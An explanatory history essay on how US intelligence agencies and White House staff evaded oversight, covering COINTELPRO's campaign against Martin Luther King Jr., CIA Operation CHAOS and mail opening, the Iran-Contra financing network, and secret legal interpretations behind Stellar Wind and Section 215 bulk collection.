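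FBI agents tapped King's telephone, hid microphones in his hotel rooms and used nearly every other surveillance technique they had. Attorney General Robert Kennedy received information from the wiretap, some of it political. The FBI wanted details of the private lives of King and his advisers that it could use to "completely discredit" them.

In January 1964, within days of *Time* magazine naming Martin Luther King Jr. its "Man of the Year", the FBI decided to "take him off his pedestal" and to pick and promote its own candidate to lead Black Americans. It tried to turn members of Congress, foreign heads of state, churches, universities and the press against him. It also used a friend who chaired the board of a national magazine to delay an article King had written.

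The FBI also mailed King a recording from the hotel microphones. One agent testified that this was an attempt to destroy King's marriage. King and his advisers understood the enclosed note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. The committee attributed this interpretation to them and did not claim to know what the sender intended.

King remained a target until his death in 1968. That March, FBI headquarters told its field offices to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could unify the black nationalist movement. It named King as a possible messiah because he might abandon nonviolence, so the FBI was targeting a man it acknowledged to be nonviolent for something he might do later.

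The campaign against King also shows that the figure of 2,370 undercounts the FBI's disruptive actions. The Church Committee found that agents filed actions against King as ordinary investigations, even when nobody could reasonably call them investigative. The bureau had never clearly defined COINTELPRO, so the count may also omit other disruptive actions that agents filed as investigations.

### What the FBI told its overseers

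When the committee asked who outside the FBI had known about COINTELPRO, the bureau searched its files and found evidence that it had given some notice of the programs against the Communist Party and the Klan. In May 1958 Hoover wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and an aide to President Eisenhower about a program "designed to promote disruption" in the party. In 1965 he told Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach that the FBI was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan, and Katzenbach wrote back to congratulate him on his informants.

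Hoover also had briefing papers for his secret testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee. The paper for the 1963 budget refers to "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare" against the Communist Party. But there are no transcripts of the testimony, and someone had crossed out passages in the papers by hand, so it is unclear how much the congressmen heard.

The FBI found no document showing that it had told any outsider about the programs against the Socialist Workers Party, Black organizations or the New Left. Nor had it mentioned the techniques that could seriously hurt people. No record shows that any official who got the letters asked to know more. On this evidence, the officials went along with the disruption of communists and Klansmen, and the FBI acted without their knowledge against groups that had more sympathizers.

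Katzenbach plausibly explained this by saying that the FBI had no reason to seek approval from attorneys general who did not share Hoover's politics and would not have condoned his methods. He had an interest in saying so, but his explanation fits what the bureau chose to disclose. He also testified that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped the FBI anyway.

### How a question about foreigners produced files on Americans

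In the summer of 1967, amid riots and Vietnam War protests, President Johnson wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the unrest. That August Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had the agency set up a Special Operations Group to find out. The group's work became known as Operation CHAOS, and the main account of it is the chapter *Special Operations Group* in the Rockefeller Commission's 1975 report. Helms testified that he had acted under continuing pressure from Johnson, and an FBI memorandum written at the time supports his testimony.

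Foreign influence was a proper subject for the CIA, but to learn which protesters had foreign contacts, the group first had to know who the protesters were. It collected what other agencies had on them, mostly FBI reports, and its analysts entered every name they found into a computer index. They had too much material and too little time to judge what was relevant. For example, they opened a file on Grove Press, apparently because the American company had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. They also clipped reviews of a sexually explicit film the company had produced.

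In six years the group compiled about 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on American citizens, and indexed the names of some 300,000 people and organizations. It also sent more than 3,000 memoranda to the FBI, which until 1971 was trying to disrupt many of the same organizations.

The CIA gave Presidents Johnson and Nixon similar answers about foreign involvement in the peace movement. In November 1967 Helms gave Johnson a study that found little evidence of foreign involvement and none of significant foreign money. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, told the CIA that Nixon wanted a report in ten days on communist support for the protests. The agency replied that communists encouraged the protests with propaganda, but that it had very little evidence of funding or training and none of direction or control. It reached similar conclusions in 1970 and 1971.

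Neither White House was satisfied. Officials asked about gaps in the CIA's coverage, and the agency assigned more people to back up its finding of no foreign control. Anyone who doubted that finding could say the CIA had not looked hard enough, so it became a reason to widen the search.

CHAOS also began recruiting its own agents in October 1969, though it never had as many as 30. Most worked abroad, but some reported on Americans while establishing themselves as radicals in the United States. Three times, the CIA used agents specifically to gather domestic intelligence. It told one of them to get as close as possible to the leaders of the "May Day" demonstrations in Washington in 1971. An agent from a related project advised a congressional campaign for a time and reported on its behind-the-scenes activities. Helms testified that he had not known CHAOS agents were used domestically.

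But he did know that the law was a problem. In March 1968 he had rejected a plan to infiltrate American protest groups because it appeared to exceed the CIA's jurisdiction. In February 1969 he sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, a paper that included a section on American students, and warned him in writing that the section was "not within the charter of this Agency". So when Huston demanded more four months later, the White House can hardly have been unaware of the problem.

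The CIA did keep CHAOS from other overseers. It deliberately did not tell a team from the president's budget office about the operation, and in 1972 it refused to let its own inspector general's staff see the files. The Rockefeller Commission found no sign that anyone had consulted the CIA's general counsel. CHAOS staff said the secrecy protected the privacy of the Americans in the files and prevented misunderstandings within the agency. The commission added that the CIA's leaders knew the operation was close to a forbidden activity and expected a bad public reaction if it was exposed.

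Some CIA officers objected to CHAOS. One division wanted "nothing to do" with it because it thought the domestic work belonged to the FBI. In 1971 a group of fourteen middle managers questioned the operation's propriety in two memoranda. According to a December 1972 memorandum, Helms held that CHAOS was legitimate and could not stop simply because some people in the agency disliked it. In August 1973 William Colby, a later director, restricted the operation to collecting information abroad. The Church Committee dates the end of CHAOS to that year.

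### Opened mail and the Huston Plan

The CIA also opened Americans' mail from 1953 to 1973. According to the Church Committee, the CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 first-class letters and built an index of almost 1.5 million names. In 1968 it intercepted a letter to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president. The CHAOS group gave the mail openers a list of Americans to watch for, and got back enough letters to and from the Soviet Union to fill two filing cabinet drawers.

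The FBI opened at least 130,000 letters between 1940 and 1966, and after it stopped, it kept receiving material from the CIA's mail-opening program. CIA officials knew that opening the mail was illegal, but the concern they expressed was its "flap potential", meaning the trouble it would cause if people found out.

In June 1970 Nixon had the intelligence agencies draw up options for more domestic surveillance. Huston coordinated the work, and the result became known as the Huston Plan. In a document for the president, the heads of the CIA and FBI correctly stated that opening mail was illegal but falsely stated that it had ended. They proposed starting it again. The recommendations also included burglary. Huston later testified that nobody had objected that these methods were illegal or unconstitutional. Nixon approved the plan and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening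 mail.

This is strong evidence of escape. Much of the evidence about who knew of COINTELPRO consists of vague letters and fading memories, but here two agency heads signed a false statement to the president about a program that was still running. The FBI was receiving the CIA's material at the time, so neither agency could plausibly claim ignorance. They had no need to fear a refusal, because Nixon was willing to authorize the practice. When he changed his mind and withdrew permission, it had no effect because the CIA was already acting without it.

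However, Nixon himself had asked for more surveillance of dissenters and was briefly ready to approve crimes to get it. He and Johnson had pushed the CIA into expanding CHAOS, and every FBI witness described tremendous pressure to do something about the groups that COINTELPRO targeted. How to divide the blame is still disputed, but an agency could respond eagerly to a president's demands and still deceive him about its methods.

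### How the programs came to light

COINTELPRO became public after burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, on March 8, 1971, and took documents that newspapers then published. Some of the documents carried the heading "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the bureau. On April 27 the FBI ended all the programs for "security reasons", but invited field offices to propose further actions in exceptional cases. The Church Committee learned of three later operations of the same type. It could not rule out more, because looking for them would have meant searching over 500,000 case files.

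Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, saw the unfamiliar word "COINTELPRO" and sued for other documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Justice Department released some in the fall of 1973. Attorney General William Saxbe then asked Henry Petersen, the official who had come across the NSA's watch list the year before, to lead a study of COINTELPRO. Petersen's lawyers worked mainly from FBI summaries that left out the targets' names. His committee advised against a criminal investigation, partly because Hoover had personally approved each program and partly because it considered the interference with free speech "insubstantial". The Church Committee objected that Petersen's group had reached this result by breaking the actions down into small percentages. Poison-pen letters to spouses might be only 1 percent of the total, but that did not lessen the harm to the people who got them.

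Seymour Hersh's report on the CIA appeared on the front page of the New York Times on December 22, 1974. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, Hersh wrote that the agency had violated its charter by spying on antiwar activists for more than a decade. "More than a decade" does not fit CHAOS, which was only seven years old, though the CIA had been opening mail for much longer. The Rockefeller Commission's findings supported his main point. Former CIA officials and some senators called for an inquiry. Many in Congress were already uneasy because the Senate's Watergate investigation had revealed in 1973 that the executive branch had ordered intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable domestic operations.

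### The agencies' defense

FBI officials argued that they had faced real violence and that the country expected them to stop it. "There were policemen killed in those days," Moore testified. "There were bombs thrown." Kelley, the FBI's director, said in 1974 that doing less would have been "an abdication of its responsibilities to the American people". He later acknowledged some substantial abuses, but maintained that agents had done what they believed the president, the attorney general, Congress and the public wanted.

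The Church Committee did list cases in which informants had helped prevent violence, including a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks. But these successes came from watching people who were planning crimes, and they do little to justify sending anonymous letters to targets' spouses. In a review of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that 1.3 percent led to a conviction and about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI replied that it was unfair to concentrate on individuals rather than groups.

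The case for disruption itself rests mostly on the Klan program, which Moore considered one of the most effective he had seen. The head of the COINTELPRO unit thought the FBI might have managed without these techniques, but perhaps not as well or as quickly. Moore said only that he hoped the program against Black organizations had helped, and no FBI witness thought the New Left program had been generally effective.

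In its defense, the CIA could say that two presidents had repeatedly asked it about foreign influence. The Rockefeller Commission accepted that their demands had encouraged the agency to stretch its legal limits and sometimes exceed them. This defense does not apply to the mail opening, which began fourteen years before CHAOS and which the agency told Nixon it had stopped.

FBI witnesses also complained that Congress had given them no adequate laws to use against dangerous groups. But the supervisor of the program against Black organizations admitted that he did not believe Congress could have passed a law letting the FBI prevent violence by stunting an organization's growth, "because of something called the United States Constitution".

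## How did Iran-Contra get around Congress's control of money?

The Iran-Contra affair was a pair of secret operations that President Reagan's staff ran between 1984 and 1986. In one, they armed the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua, after Congress had cut off their military aid. In the other, they sold missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Some of the profits from the missile sales went to the contras. The fullest account is the joint report of the House and Senate select committees (Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair, 1987).

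### Why money is a check on secret programs

Under the Constitution, the government may spend only what Congress has appropriated. This limits secret programs too, because they need money for planes, pilots and weapons. Congress can approve a classified budget without publishing it, and it can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular purpose. This check did little against SHAMROCK or COINTELPRO, since most members did not know they were funding them. Congress did know about US funding for the Contras in Nicaragua, and it voted to prohibit it.

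Reagan authorized the CIA to support the contras in December 1981. The administration first told Congress that it only wanted to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. Many members suspected that it wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas, and in December 1982 Congress forbade the use of federal money for that purpose. This was the first of the Boland amendments, named after Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat. A year later Congress capped aid to the contras at $24 million. In the spring of 1984 the press reported that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors, and support for the policy fell further.

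On October 12, 1984, Reagan signed a spending bill with a much stricter Boland amendment. It barred any agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money on the contras' military operations. The ban lasted until October 1986.

In the summer of 1983, the CIA asked the Defense Department for free military equipment that it could stockpile and give to the contras the following year even if Congress cut off funding. The plan failed because the Defense Department would not provide the equipment for free.

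### Other people's money

Reagan told his aides to keep the contras together "body and soul". The job went to the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House body that normally advises the president. The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and his successor, Vice Admiral John Poindexter, left the daily work to Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North. In May 1984 a CIA officer introduced North to contra leaders in Honduras as his replacement if Congress cut off aid.

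That month McFarlane persuaded Saudi Arabia to give the contras $1 million a month, according to the Office of the Independent Counsel, which later prosecuted the affair. The Saudis added $24 million in 1985. In all, foreign governments gave $34 million and private Americans about $2.7 million. North spoke to the private donors, and some were photographed with the president.

Secretary of State George Shultz had objected to asking other countries for money, so nobody told him about the Saudi gifts. Nobody told Langhorne Motley, the State Department official responsible for the region, either. He unknowingly gave Congress a false assurance that the administration was not seeking such contributions, and conceded that the Boland amendment prohibited doing so.

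At first the donors paid into accounts that the contras controlled. In July 1985 North began directing the money to a private network run by Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner, Albert Hakim. Secord coined the network's name, the *Enterprise*, in interviews in 1987, according to the Office of the Independent Counsel. By the summer of 1986 the Enterprise had five aircraft, an airfield, a stockpile of weapons, and secure communications equipment that North had obtained from the NSA.

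William Casey, the CIA's director, hid the operation from most of the agency's career employees, though some CIA officers in Central America helped with it. The White House had mainly moved the agency's work to people Congress was not watching, rather than persuading a reluctant agency to break the law.

### Missiles for hostages

In the summer of 1985 Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran, which had influence over the groups holding seven Americans in Lebanon. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger repeatedly objected, but Reagan went ahead. Israel sent Iran 504 antitank missiles, and one hostage came home.

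The first money for the contras was left over from a failed delivery. In November 1985 an Israeli intermediary paid the Enterprise $1 million to transport 80 antiaircraft missiles to Iran in four shipments. The Iranians called off the deal after 18 missiles. According to the committees' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the Enterprise had spent about $150,000 on flights and had $850,317 left. Secord testified that the Israelis told North to use the money as he wished, and that he and North agreed to spend it on the contras.

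After that, North helped set prices high enough to leave a surplus. In February 1986 the Enterprise collected $10 million for 1,000 antitank missiles, for which it paid the CIA $3.7 million. Transport and other costs reduced the surplus to about $5.5 million. Iran was supposed to secure the release of all the remaining hostages after the first 500 missiles, but none were freed. By November 1986 the arms sales had freed three hostages and left the Enterprise with a surplus of $16.1 million.

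### The Enterprise's accounts

A panel that Reagan appointed, the Tower Commission, could not prove in February 1987 that any of the money had reached the contras. It also could not account for $22.8 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *THE TOWER COMMISSION REPORT* (1987) recounts. The congressional committees got further because they had the ledgers of the Swiss firm that managed the Enterprise's money. The abridged edition of their report, Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988), gives these totals for December 1984 to December 1986:

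| Income | $ million | Spending | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sales to Iran | 31.3 | Central America | 16.5 |
| Arms sales to the contras | 11.3 | Iran operations | 15.2 |
| Donations for the contras | 3.9 | Projects elsewhere | 3.1 |
| Arms sales to the CIA | 1.2 | Other | 1.0 |
| Interest and other | 0.3 | | |
| **Total** | **48.0** | **Total** | **35.8** |

The contras paid for their arms largely with Saudi money, so much of the second line is really a foreign government's gift.

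The committees used subtraction to calculate the diversion of Iranian money to the contras. The Enterprise had about $1 million just before the first Iranian money arrived and received another $2.4 million in donations. It then spent about $7.2 million on the contras, so at least $3.8 million must have come from the missile sales. This was less than a quarter of the surplus from Iran. Poindexter testified that he thought the contras were getting all of the surplus.

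Much of the rest stayed with the people who ran the network. The network took in $12.2 million more than it spent. Secord, Hakim and an associate, Thomas Clines, took about $4.4 million of this as commissions, an average markup of 38 percent on the arms. Hakim agreed at the hearings that he was negotiating with himself when he set his profit. He and Secord took another $2.2 million for business ventures and personal use, some of which went toward Secord's Porsche. About $5.6 million was still in the accounts when the operation ended. The partners' last arms deal was for weapons that never reached the contras. They sold the weapons at a loss of about $1 million and paid themselves $861,327.

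The appropriations process would have required someone to account for this money. By avoiding Congress's control of spending, the NSC staff also gave up most of their own control over how the money was spent.

### The finding that Congress did not see

The law at the time required the president to make a *finding* before any covert operation, which meant determining that the operation was important to national security. Reagan's own rules required findings to be in writing. Congress had introduced findings in the 1970s so that a president could no longer approve an operation ambiguously and deny it later. A 1980 law also required the president to notify the two intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he could tell only eight congressional leaders in advance, and if he gave no advance notice, he still had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion".

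Reagan signed no finding before the 1985 missile shipments. In early December he signed one that retroactively approved the November shipment and described it as a straight trade of arms for hostages. He signed another on January 6, 1986. The CIA's general counsel then warned that letting Israel resell American weapons might violate the Arms Export Control Act. On January 17 Reagan signed a new finding under which the United States would sell to Iran directly. Poindexter recommended not reporting the sales to Congress, and Reagan agreed.

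Reagan did not even tell the eight leaders. Congress found out only after a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales on November 3, 1986 (Levin Center, *The Iran-Contra Affair*, 2022). The law required "timely" notice without setting a deadline, but more than nine months of silence is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

No presidential finding covered the NSC staff's support for the contras or the diversion. Poindexter testified that he kept the diversion from Reagan so that the president could deny knowing of it, although findings were supposed to make such denials impossible.

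### What the intelligence committees were told

In August 1985 the New York Times reported that North was raising money for the contras and giving them military advice. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, asked McFarlane about it in a closed hearing the next month. McFarlane denied it all. Members were skeptical and asked the question in several ways, Hamilton later recalled, but he then told McFarlane, "I for one am willing to take you at your word," and the committee dropped the matter.

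In August 1986 North himself told members of the same committee that he was neither raising funds for the contras nor advising them. On October 5 Nicaraguan forces shot down one of Secord's planes and captured a crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. Elliott Abrams, Motley's successor, testified to the committee that the US government had no part in the flight. Two senior CIA officials sitting beside him knew this was wrong and did not correct him.

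When Attorney General Edwin Meese began an inquiry that November, North and his secretary shredded so many documents that the machine jammed. Poindexter tore up the only signed copy of the December 1985 finding because he thought it would embarrass the president. But North failed to destroy a memorandum about the diversion, and Meese's staff found it on November 22. North later admitted that he had helped make "false" and "misleading" statements to Congress.

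This is a more serious failure of oversight than Senator Stennis's refusal to be briefed in the 1970s. By 1985 Congress had a permanent committee with a right to the information. Its chairman had a good lead from the press and asked the right official the right question, but still did not get the truth. A legal right to be told does little good if officials will lie and the overseer has no independent way to check. Hamilton said afterward that he had been wrong to take McFarlane's word but had had little choice. His committee could have pursued the newspaper report further. Still, getting the answer in 1987 took the two select committees almost eleven months, with subpoenas, nearly 100 staff and unusual cooperation from the White House.

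The cutoff still forced the operation to depend on foreign donors and private contractors, and it gave investigators a clear law to judge officials by.

### Casey's self-financing organization

On July 10, 1987, North testified that CIA director Casey had wanted an overseas entity that was "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies" and able to carry out operations like the one in Nicaragua. If North was right, Casey wanted a permanent way to run such operations anywhere in the world without asking Congress for money.

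The evidence about Casey is weak. He had died two months earlier, and North had an interest in sharing the blame. Before his final illness, Casey said he had learned of the diversion only shortly before it became public. Two of his senior colleagues at the CIA, John McMahon and Clair George, said he would not have approved such a plan, although a jury later convicted George of lying to Congress.

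There is better evidence that somebody was building an organization of this kind. In February 1986, at North's request, Hakim had a chart drawn up showing companies to collect money, companies to hold it for operations in South America, the Middle East and Africa, and companies to carry them out. The Enterprise bought a ship for covert operations, paid for radios for a foreign political party, and put $2 million into a reserve for future projects. If Hakim died, control of the reserve would pass to Secord, and then to North. According to the committees, the idea had "become operational". That seems fair for Central America, but the rest of the network was still mostly a plan.

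### The minority's case

Eight of the Republicans on the committees rejected these conclusions. In *Minority Report*, Cheney, Broomfield and colleagues called the affair a matter of "mistakes in judgment, and nothing more". They argued that the Constitution makes the president the country's leader in foreign policy, and that a law that intrudes on his powers violates the rule of law just as surely as an official who breaks a valid law. They also argued that Congress's control of money did not make it supreme.

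The minority also blamed Congress for the Boland amendments, which it considered vague and constantly changing. The 1984 text left room to argue that the NSC staff, as an advisory body, was not an agency "involved in intelligence activities", which would mean the administration had stayed within the letter of the law. The minority conceded that the diversion raised legal questions, and considered it a close call whether the Iranians' payments belonged to the government or to Secord and Hakim. It attributed the secrecy around Iran to a fear of leaks, which it considered justified.

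The majority of the Iran-Contra committees answered that the Constitution divides power over foreign policy between Congress and the president, and quoted Reagan saying so to Congress in 1983. If Congress had wavered over the contras, it was partly because the administration kept changing its reasons for supporting them. A president who could replace a refused appropriation with foreign gifts, or with money from selling government property, would have little need for Congress. As for leaks, North himself testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about his operation, while Congress was one of the few interested parties that did not.

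The minority's complaint about the wording of the amendments has some force, but its constitutional argument does less to excuse the officials involved. A president who believes Congress has exceeded its powers can veto the bill or openly refuse to comply, and let the courts or voters decide who is right. Reagan signed the bill, and his staff disobeyed it in secret. Even Cheney and the rest of the minority thought the administration should have forced a public confrontation, and they deplored the falsified records.

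### Prosecutions and pardons

In December 1986 a panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as independent counsel, a prosecutor outside the normal control of the Justice Department. He charged 14 people and obtained 11 convictions, according to the Office of the Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions*. McFarlane and Abrams pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and Secord pleaded guilty to making false statements to it. Most of those convicted got probation, and only Clines went to prison, for tax offenses.

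Juries convicted North on three charges in 1989 and Poindexter on five in 1990, but appeals courts set both verdicts aside. Congress had given the two men immunity so that they would testify at its hearings, so prosecutors could not use that testimony against them. The hearings were televised nationally, and the judges ruled that they might have influenced witnesses at the trials. The immunity let Congress learn what happened sooner, but it undid the two most important convictions. Walsh considered it the greatest obstacle his investigation faced.

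Secrecy blocked other charges. Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, faced trial for false statements and obstruction, but the judge dismissed the case after Attorney General Richard Thornburgh refused to release classified information that the judge considered relevant to the defense. The main conspiracy charge against North, which covered the secret war and the use of the Iranian profits, never reached a jury for a similar reason. The trial judge had ruled that the charge described a crime, but the administration would not release material that was still classified though, in the view of the Office of the Independent Counsel, no longer secret. Because the executive branch decides what stays classified, it could end a prosecution of its own officials without having to defend what they had done.

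On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush, Reagan's former vice president, pardoned six people: McFarlane, Abrams, Weinberger and three CIA officials. Weinberger, who had opposed the missile sales from the start, was due to stand trial twelve days later on charges of perjury and false statements to investigators. When Walsh's final report came out, Bush called the affair "a political dispute between the executive and legislative branches over foreign policy", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

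## What is secret law, and how has it authorized intelligence programs?

Secret law means classified rules and interpretations of the law. After September 11, 2001, for example, the government had secret legal opinions that its surveillance programs were lawful. In the Iran-Contra affair, by contrast, officials secretly evaded public laws.

Secret law differs from secret facts. The FBI has to hide the name of a suspected spy whose phone it is tapping, and few people would object. But the rules for what it must show a judge before tapping a phone are public, so anyone can decide whether they are good ones. When the government keeps its reading of a statute secret, the published text can mislead people. They might read that the government may collect "relevant" records without knowing that it takes "relevant" to cover nearly everyone's records.

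### Legal cover

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the executive branch what the law allows. Its opinions bind officials unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. They also protect people from prosecution for carrying out a program. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) makes it a crime for an official to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes, but the case would have to be brought by the Justice Department, whose own advice the official had followed. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the office in 2003 and 2004, compared this power in his memoir to granting a pardon in advance.

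This protection is reasonable up to a point, because an NSA analyst cannot research the constitutional law behind every order. But it relies on the lawyers to get the law right, and a secret opinion gives the same protection even if almost nobody has checked it.

### Stellar Wind

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept, without warrants, international calls and emails that it linked to al Qaeda, even when one party was in the United States. He also let the agency collect records of Americans' calls and internet communications in bulk. The program was code-named Stellar Wind.

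John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first opinion on the program on November 2, four weeks after it began. He argued that Congress had not clearly tried to restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches for national security, and that FISA should not be read as restricting it. This is hard to reconcile with a FISA provision he did not discuss, which allows fifteen days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declares war.

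Hardly anyone could have pointed this out. Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, an intelligence lawyer, were the only other Justice Department officials who knew of the program in its early years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Goldsmith wrote that before he arrived, even the NSA's own lawyers could not see the department's legal analysis. The newspaper, citing a report by five agencies' inspectors general, said Ashcroft approved the program for two and a half years under a "misimpression".

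The inspectors general published an unclassified version of that report in July 2009. The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) noted that this version criticized the opinions. The Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, was then suing to obtain the opinions. A New York Times summary, reposted by Nancy Pelosi's office, said that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear. The public got part of the classified version only after the Times sued for it, according to the Justice Department's inspector general.

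### The confrontation of March 2004

After Yoo left in 2003, Goldsmith and another lawyer, Patrick Philbin, reviewed his work. They concluded that he had described parts of the program inaccurately and that his opinions could not support all of it. In early March 2004 the Justice Department told the White House that it would not certify the program in its existing form. Bush's authorization was about to expire, and Ashcroft was seriously ill in the hospital. His deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place and refused to sign.

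On the evening of March 10, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey heard they were coming and got there first. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2007 that Ashcroft had explained his objections and said that in any case Comey was now the attorney general. The next day Bush renewed the program with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign. Bush talked to Comey and Mueller on March 12 and agreed to changes, and the bulk collection of internet records stopped later that month.

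The episode shows that lawyers inside the executive branch can check a president. But more than two years passed before anyone with the authority to object read the opinions closely, and even then Bush went ahead without the lawyers' approval until he faced mass resignations. The public could not object because it knew nothing of the program until the New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005.

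### A court order for internet records

The administration then asked the FISA court to authorize the collection of internet records. The court did so on July 14, 2004, according to *FOIA Cases*, a list of lawsuits by the privacy group EPIC. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the court's presiding judge, wrote the opinion. According to the blog emptywheel, she was only the second judge on the court to be told about Stellar Wind.

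Kollar-Kotelly's opinion applied a part of FISA that covers *pen registers*, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials but not what people say. The government normally uses one on a particular phone or email account. She held that the law also allowed the NSA to collect addressing information in bulk. Georgetown Law's *Document Links* quotes her acknowledging that the volume would be "enormous" and would include people in the United States who were "not the subject of any FBI investigation".

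*The November NSA Trove II* (Bennett 2013) explains how the judge reached her decision. The statute required the government to certify that the information was relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the government claimed that she could not examine the basis for that certification. She was not persuaded, but instead of deciding the question, she assumed that she could examine it and then deferred heavily to officials' judgment of the threat. She also cited Supreme Court cases that allowed searches of people nobody suspected, such as drug tests for high school students and checkpoints for drunk drivers. Those cases were about whether a search is *reasonable* under the Fourth Amendment, whereas the statute required the information to be *relevant*. Bennett calls her reliance on them "somewhat eccentric".

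Kollar-Kotelly limited who could access the records and what they could search for, but not how much the NSA could collect. Only ten NSA administrators could have access to the records, and analysts needed a reasonable suspicion about an email address or other identifier before searching for it. They could not pick an American's address solely because of speech that the First Amendment protects.

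### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

On May 24, 2006, the FISA court first approved the bulk collection of telephone records, which until then had rested on the president's authority alone. The court relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed after the September 11 attacks. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized investigation. Judges renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

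The 2006 order did not explain why all these records were relevant, and the court wrote no full opinion on the question until August 2013. The reasoning came from the 2004 opinion, which later government applications cited, as emptywheel showed by comparing the declassified documents. It goes roughly like this:

1. The FBI is investigating terrorist groups, and some of their members use telephones.
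2. Nobody knows in advance which calls are theirs.
3. The NSA can find those calls by starting from a suspicious number and tracing its contacts, but only if it already holds the records of everyone it might need to trace.
4. So the full collection is necessary for finding the few records that matter.
5. A collection that is necessary to an investigation is relevant to it, even if almost every record in it concerns innocent people.

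The first three steps are plausible. The fourth is more doubtful, since the NSA could have asked telephone companies for the contacts of each suspicious number. But the argument's main flaw is in the fifth step. In ordinary use, a record is relevant to an investigation if it bears on what the investigators want to know. A call between a dentist and her patient has no bearing on al Qaeda. On the government's reading, that call is relevant because it is in the same database as a call that does bear on al Qaeda. Kollar-Kotelly answered in 2004 that relevance did not require a "tight fit" between the amount collected and the small part that would prove useful.

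Her point is reasonable when the demand is limited. A grand jury investigating fraud can demand a company's accounts for a whole year, though most entries will be innocent. Courts allow this because nobody can sort the accounts before seeing them. But the company must have some connection to the suspected crime, and the accounts must cover a period when the crime might have occurred. The telephone orders had no such limits. The reasoning behind them would also let the government collect all bank, travel or medical records, since terrorists use banks, take planes and see doctors. If "relevant" allows all of that, it is hard to see why Congress put the word in the statute.

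The phrase "an authorized investigation" also poses a problem, because it suggests that the government wants records for a particular inquiry. The NSA instead collected the records to have them ready for questions that might come up later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for these reasons that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

The many FISA court approvals are some evidence for the government's reading of the law, especially because they came from many different judges. But the judges normally heard only from the government. A footnote in FISC's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), the court's first full opinion on the telephone program, describes a hearing with Justice Department lawyers and witnesses from the FBI and the NSA. Nobody appeared for the people whose records were at stake. The first appeals court to hear from both sides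 rejected the government's reading.

### The warnings of 2011

Section 215 was due to expire in May 2011. Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew how the government was reading it and thought Congress should not renew it on that basis. Wyden warned the Senate that the government had secretly reinterpreted the Patriot Act and that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. The two senators could not say what the interpretation was. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the Senate can punish a member who reveals classified information.

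Wyden and Udall could therefore warn about Section 215 but not explain their concern, and Congress renewed the provision. Anyone who took the warning seriously and read the provision would have found the word "relevant" but no sign of its secret meaning.

Two years later, when the program was public, the FISA court cited this renewal in the government's favor. One of its judges conceded that the definition of relevance was broad, but reasoned that Congress had known of it when it re-enacted the law. The judge wrote that many members were aware of the program in 2011 and that every member had the opportunity to learn about it. Judges often reason this way about published rulings, presuming that Congress accepts the courts' interpretation of a statute if it renews the statute unchanged.

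This inference is much weaker when the ruling is secret. Members who had not read the classified material were voting on the public text. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee held briefings but did not give other House members the Justice Department's written account of the program. Members who did know about the secret interpretation could not explain their objections to constituents or ask an outside lawyer whether it was sound. Voters who had never heard of the program could not hold members responsible for approving it. At most, some legislators consented in 2011, and that consent may have depended partly on secrecy, since Congress banned the bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 in June 2015, after the program became public.

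Defenders of the secrecy say that publishing the interpretation would have exposed intelligence sources and methods. This is a serious point, because if the government had announced that Section 215 covered everyone's telephone records, any terrorist could have guessed that the NSA was collecting them. Defenders also say that Congress set up the intelligence committees to consider such matters on the public's behalf.

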